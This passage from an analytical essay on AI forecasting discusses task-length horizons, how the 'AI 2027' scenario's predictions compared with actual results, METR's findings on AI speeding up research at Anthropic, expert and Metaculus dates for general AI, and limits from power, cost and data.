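The panel's longer forecast is harder to understand. The median expert gave an even chance that a model would reach an 80 percent horizon of eight hours by 2030. Together with the experts' forecast for 2026, this implies that the horizon would double every seven months until December and then take about three years to double again. Superforecasters expected eight hours by 2028 and the public by 2037. A panellist might have had good reason to expect a sharp slowdown, as did anyone who foresaw the end of clock-speed growth in 2003.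 But the medians come from separate questions, and many people may have answered the second without checking it against the first.

### AI 2027 and the scenario's pace

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI takes over AI research and far exceeds human abilities by the end of 2027. Its forecast of task length grew faster than exponentially, meaning that each doubling took less time than the one before. If every doubling takes a fixed share less time than the last, the total time has a limit:

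time for unlimited doublings = first doubling time ÷ share saved

If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. If each takes 5 percent less, this happens after 80 months. Nothing real becomes infinite, but the formula shows that a small change in an assumption can move the date by years, and a few early data points are hardly enough to distinguish 5 percent from 10.

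The early results fell short of the scenario. According to comments in the thread by tdo, its curve gave an 80 percent horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. The record in May 2026 was still about three hours. The scenario also predicted a best score of 85 percent in August 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs, but the actual best was about 75 percent. The forecasters later graded their numerical predictions for 2025 and found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, although their later figures were higher. At 65 percent, the events the scenario describes for December 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029.

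Kokotajlo moved his expected date later, then earlier again. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him in November 2026 as expecting a rapid, self-reinforcing burst of AI progress "in 2027 after all". The main new evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports their finding that Anthropic's index of test scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, with much uncertainty. That would mean AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate.

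This was more than informed people had expected. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year and that METR's team had not expected a large one. Zvi places the result several months ahead of *AI 2027*. The scenario, which was too fast on task length and test scores in 2025, may therefore have been too slow on how much AI would speed up research in 2026.

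The evidence has serious gaps. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying the information could help competitors. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations, including that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that much of the public gain came from Anthropic catching up with rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to higher spending and other inputs.

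Some of the resulting forecasts can be checked soon. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said there was a "reasonable chance" of a world in which AI causes a catastrophe within six months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks there is a somewhat less than 50% chance that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027, and he worries that others now treat that year as the baseline.

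### Dates for general AI

Forecasts of when general AI will arrive vary widely, partly because they define it differently. On Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and 2026, and stood at August 2028 in July 2026. To qualify, a single system must pass a version of the Turing test, a language puzzle and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game. A harder Metaculus question had a median of October 2032.

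LEAP's definition is stricter. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median year is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Without that assumption, the experts' median answers imply a 40 percent chance by 2050 and an even chance by about 2057.

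It may seem odd that people expected weakly general AI later in the same period in which models kept beating forecasts. But a date depends on the distance as well as the speed:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(task length needed ÷ task length now)

Suppose that in early 2025, when the best horizon was one hour, a forecaster expects it to double every seven months and thinks general AI needs a horizon of eight hours. That would take three doublings, or 21 months, so the forecaster predicts general AI in late 2026. Suppose the horizon actually doubles every four months, but general AI needs a horizon of a working year, about 2,000 hours. That takes 11 doublings, or 44 months, so general AI arrives in late 2028. The forecaster underestimated how fast the horizon would grow but still predicted general AI two years too early. Simon may have made a similar mistake in 1965 when he predicted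 that machines would match all human work within twenty years.

How far AI still has to go is at least as uncertain as how fast it is improving. The table starts from a task length of 16 hours in spring 2026.

| Doubling time | Horizon of one working month | Horizon of one working year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | spring 2028 | spring 2030 |
| 4 months | spring 2027 | summer 2028 |
| 89 days | early 2027 | late 2027 |

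*AI 2027* estimated that AI would substantially speed up its own development at a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months, though the figure might be quite different on METR's scale. If Naam is right about work inside AI companies, the distance is greater than any entry in the table assumes.

Under-predictions of test scores show up quickly, but a forecast date for general AI can't be proved too late until such a system arrives. LEAP's date of 2050 may turn out to be far too late. For now, only dates that have already passed can be proved wrong, and all of those were too early.

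### Is a limit near?

Clock speed stopped rising because of heat, and the nearest equivalent limit for AI is electrical power. By Veedrac's figures, AI chips became about 2.9 times as energy-efficient in four years, or 1.3 times a year. If the computing used in the largest training runs grows 3.6-fold a year and runs stay the same length, their power use must grow about 2.8-fold a year. If the largest run draws 100 megawatts today, the largest in four years would draw about 6,000, the output of several large power stations. Developers can spread a run over several sites or make it last longer, but at this rate neither would help for long.

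Money sets a similar limit. If computing power keeps growing at today's rate and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year, a run that costs $1 billion now will cost $1 trillion in less than seven years. The same calculation showed that the 2018 trend could not last, but growth is slower now, so the limit would come later. Chip factories take years to build, so the supply of chips could hold growth back before the money runs out. Each of these limits would slow the growth of computing power, so a forecast that extended today's rate through the 2030s would be too high, as the roadmap's forecasts of clock speed were.

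Data may run short too, because people have written only so much text. Developers have partly made up for this with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. It may also have given a one-time boost. If a developer raises the share of computing used for this training from 1 percent to 50, the amount used doubles more than five times, even without growth in total computing. After that, the share can at most double.

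The counterargument is that progress will move to a different measure, as it did when chip designers turned from clock speed to extra cores. AI has already gone through one such change. Astral Codex Ten dates a bend in the growth of task length to around 2024, when developers found that models do better with more computing per answer. Better algorithms can also increase effective computing when the supply of chips does not grow. The Indian Express reports that METR is confident Anthropic's recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training computing. METR saw no significant bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind several times during the investigation and said it was not confident.

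AI that improves AI research could offset a limit on progress, but computers also helped engineers design faster chips, and that did not keep clock speeds rising as quickly as before. Companies or governments might also decide to slow AI development, which no trend line accounts for.

The shift to multi-core chips suggests how a change in the measure of progress could affect forecasts. Extra cores sped up graphics and AI thousands of times over but did little for programs that had to run one step at a time. Training AI models on checkable answers seems to have similarly uneven effects. Models have improved quickly in coding and mathematics, but in METR's November tests they were weak at choosing what is worth testing. If that pattern lasts, today's forecasts of AI progress could be far too low for software and far too high for work that depends on judgement.
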